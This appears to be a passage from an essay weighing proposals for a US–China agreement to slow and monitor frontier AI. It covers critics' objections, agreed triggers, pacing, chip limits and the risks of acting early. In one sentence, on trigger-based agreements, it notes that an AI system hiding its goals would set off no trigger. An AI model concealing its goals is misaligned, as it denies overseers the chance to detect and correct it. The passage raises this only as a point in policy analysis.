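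China may not feel that fear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident, rising power might not believe it needed one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it means whichever country wants a deal more at a given time also has less to offer.

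The same essay objects that Plan A does not explain how the two governments would settle disputes, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators approve it but American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents threaten each other by phone until they reach a compromise. If they failed, the main remaining sanction would be to destroy each other's data centres.

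The team member answered that even loosely organised transparency would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for something more formal. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a goal, but it does little to address the timetable. Governments would want to know how disputes would be settled before they exposed their economies to a rival, and working that out could take as long as any other part of the talks.

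An American president would also need help at home. Friedman points out that companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. The governments of Canada, Mongolia and Taiwan would want something in return.

Total transparency would be especially hard to obtain. A METR evaluator writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence would welcome it, because outsiders now must justify each question to a company in advance and can miss dangers they did not know to ask about. But the evaluator calls it "a very tall order", since companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead. They expect a more limited system based on outside auditors.

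Other critics reject the plan's aims or its premises. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts the plan would work as written, because people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut development down. The journalist Timothy Lee does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, which removes most of the reason for such a plan. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a favourable review with many small reservations, says the plan's broad outline is close to what fairly competent governments would do.

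### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest reply to the argument is to prepare terms in advance. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's saying that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Plan A and the staged draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are both meant to be such plans. The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions suggest that preparation saves time. But governments had already discussed those terms with each other, whereas private American groups wrote both AI drafts and neither government has adopted them. A plan was also prepared in the case of Hiroshima, but it failed because the two sides could not agree on who would give up what first.

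Governments could instead agree now on the evidence that would make them act. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested this in response to Plan A. People who expect AI to be disruptive and people who do not would agree on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, and promise to be much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Suppose a sceptical government would lose 20 units from a slowdown and sees a 5% chance of the triggers. It expects to lose 1 unit by making the promise. A worried government that would gain 50 units and sees a 60% chance expects to gain 30. Both can accept the same terms because they disagree about how likely the triggers are.

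This proposal answers Yudkowsky because the two governments would build their own alarm. Mowshowitz likes it in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would expect them to honour it. He says people have repeatedly rushed past AI developments they once considered obvious red lines. The triggers might also come too late. Unemployment would probably not reach 25% until months or years after very capable AI arrived, and a system that hid its goals would not set off any trigger. Earlier signals, such as AI completing most of a laboratory's research without help, would give more time but be easier to dispute. A trigger that automatically sent inspectors into data centres would be more useful than one that required leaders to reconsider.

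Others would slow down first and use the time gained. Amodei, who has called for pacing, has spoken of an "extra year or two", and the letter "Pacing the Frontier" takes the same approach. If pacing turned a four-month doubling into an eight-month one, capabilities would grow about 2.8-fold during a year of talks instead of eightfold. Two extra years would be just enough, and one too few, for talks as long as New START's followed by the year that Alexander thinks it might take to get monitoring technology ready.

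The difficulty is that someone has to slow down before there is an agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, the United States can gain time without losing much of its lead. The argument weakens as Chinese companies come closer to the frontier, and it is unlikely to persuade a president who believes a lead is the best protection. A slower race could also prolong the uncertainty that Kreps fears.

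Limits on chips would give governments more time without requiring anyone to judge how dangerous a model was. A few factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could limit supply more quickly than they could write rules for research. Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how companies use the chips they have, such as by requiring them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. A government could impose this at home without waiting for a treaty. But better algorithms would gradually undo both measures. The United States has also so far used limits on chips against China, which makes it hard to present them to Beijing as a step towards cooperation.

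AI might speed up the process by helping to check declarations, search for hidden data centres and draft compromises. In Plan A, trustworthy AI forecasters help voters and politicians predict the effects of each policy. Such help would matter most if diplomacy could accelerate along with AI. But negotiators would still have to persuade legislatures and rivals at human speed, and each government would suspect advice from a system that the other had built. The most useful help may also come from systems so capable that an agreement should be in force before they exist.

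### The danger of acting too early

Some critics worry instead that governments will act too early. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, asked what researchers could have learned about making Mythos safe if they had paused AI in 2023. He argued that safety has improved alongside capability, and that governments should not sacrifice property rights or create powerful new institutions until they understand the risks and solutions much better. His question is a good one to ask of any proposal to buy time, because extra time helps only if people can use it. It is a weaker objection to building monitoring equipment or drafting the terms of an agreement, which researchers could have begun in 2023 without access to Mythos.

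Early rules can also target the wrong thing. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, a limit on training operations that suited today's methods would in five years permit a model that would take 243 times as many operations to train today. Regulators could tighten the limit, but each change would require new negotiations, and companies that had built their business around the old limit would resist.

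The earlier governments sign an agreement, the more time it has to collapse before the most dangerous period. Alexander notes that the START treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment over ten years is spread evenly, the risk is about 6% a year. An agreement signed two years before the most dangerous period would have an 88% chance of still being intact when that period began, but one signed ten years before would have only a 52% chance. A collapse after a long agreement could be worse than never having had one. Kokotajlo warns that the world might by then have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so the race would restart much faster. That is why Plan A includes the means to destroy new data centres.

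Political support can run out too. Tabarrok said events had undermined whatever credibility the idea of a pause once had. People remember that warnings came and nothing terrible followed, though supporters of the 2023 call for a six-month pause could reply that it was never tried. If governments made major sacrifices and the danger then did not appear for a decade, voters would probably be slower to accept the next warning, even if it was right.

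People would lose some freedom under Plan A. Ramez Naam thinks its proposals violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to be anti-authoritarian but calls its methods "profoundly authoritarian". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related fear that if the whole economy runs on AI in monitored data centres, a government able to inspect those centres could read almost anything. The Plan A team member replied that surveillance would be worse in a race won by a few companies or one state, and that the plan would still work with stronger privacy rules. Even then, citizens would have to trust governments not to use the monitoring equipment to break those rules.

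Buterin says he does not know whether AI will remain an ordinary technology or become superintelligence within a few years. For someone this uncertain, the sensible policy depends on how much must be given up for it. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100 units. Preparing for an agreement means giving up 1 unit and reduces the chance of disaster by a tenth, while halting development early means giving up 30 units and halves it. Preparation is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 10%, but the halt is worthwhile only for someone who puts it above 60%.

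The worry about acting too early therefore applies much more to restraint that requires sacrifices than to preparation. Mowshowitz compares the situation to January and February 2020, when planning for COVID-19 would have been extremely valuable even though most people thought the planners' premises were crazy. Friedman rejects Plan A as a near-term programme but supports research on verification, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, limited access to civilian data centres and conditional relief from export controls. He would make the first concessions reversible and include withdrawal periods, so that a government could correct an early mistake without abandoning cooperation.
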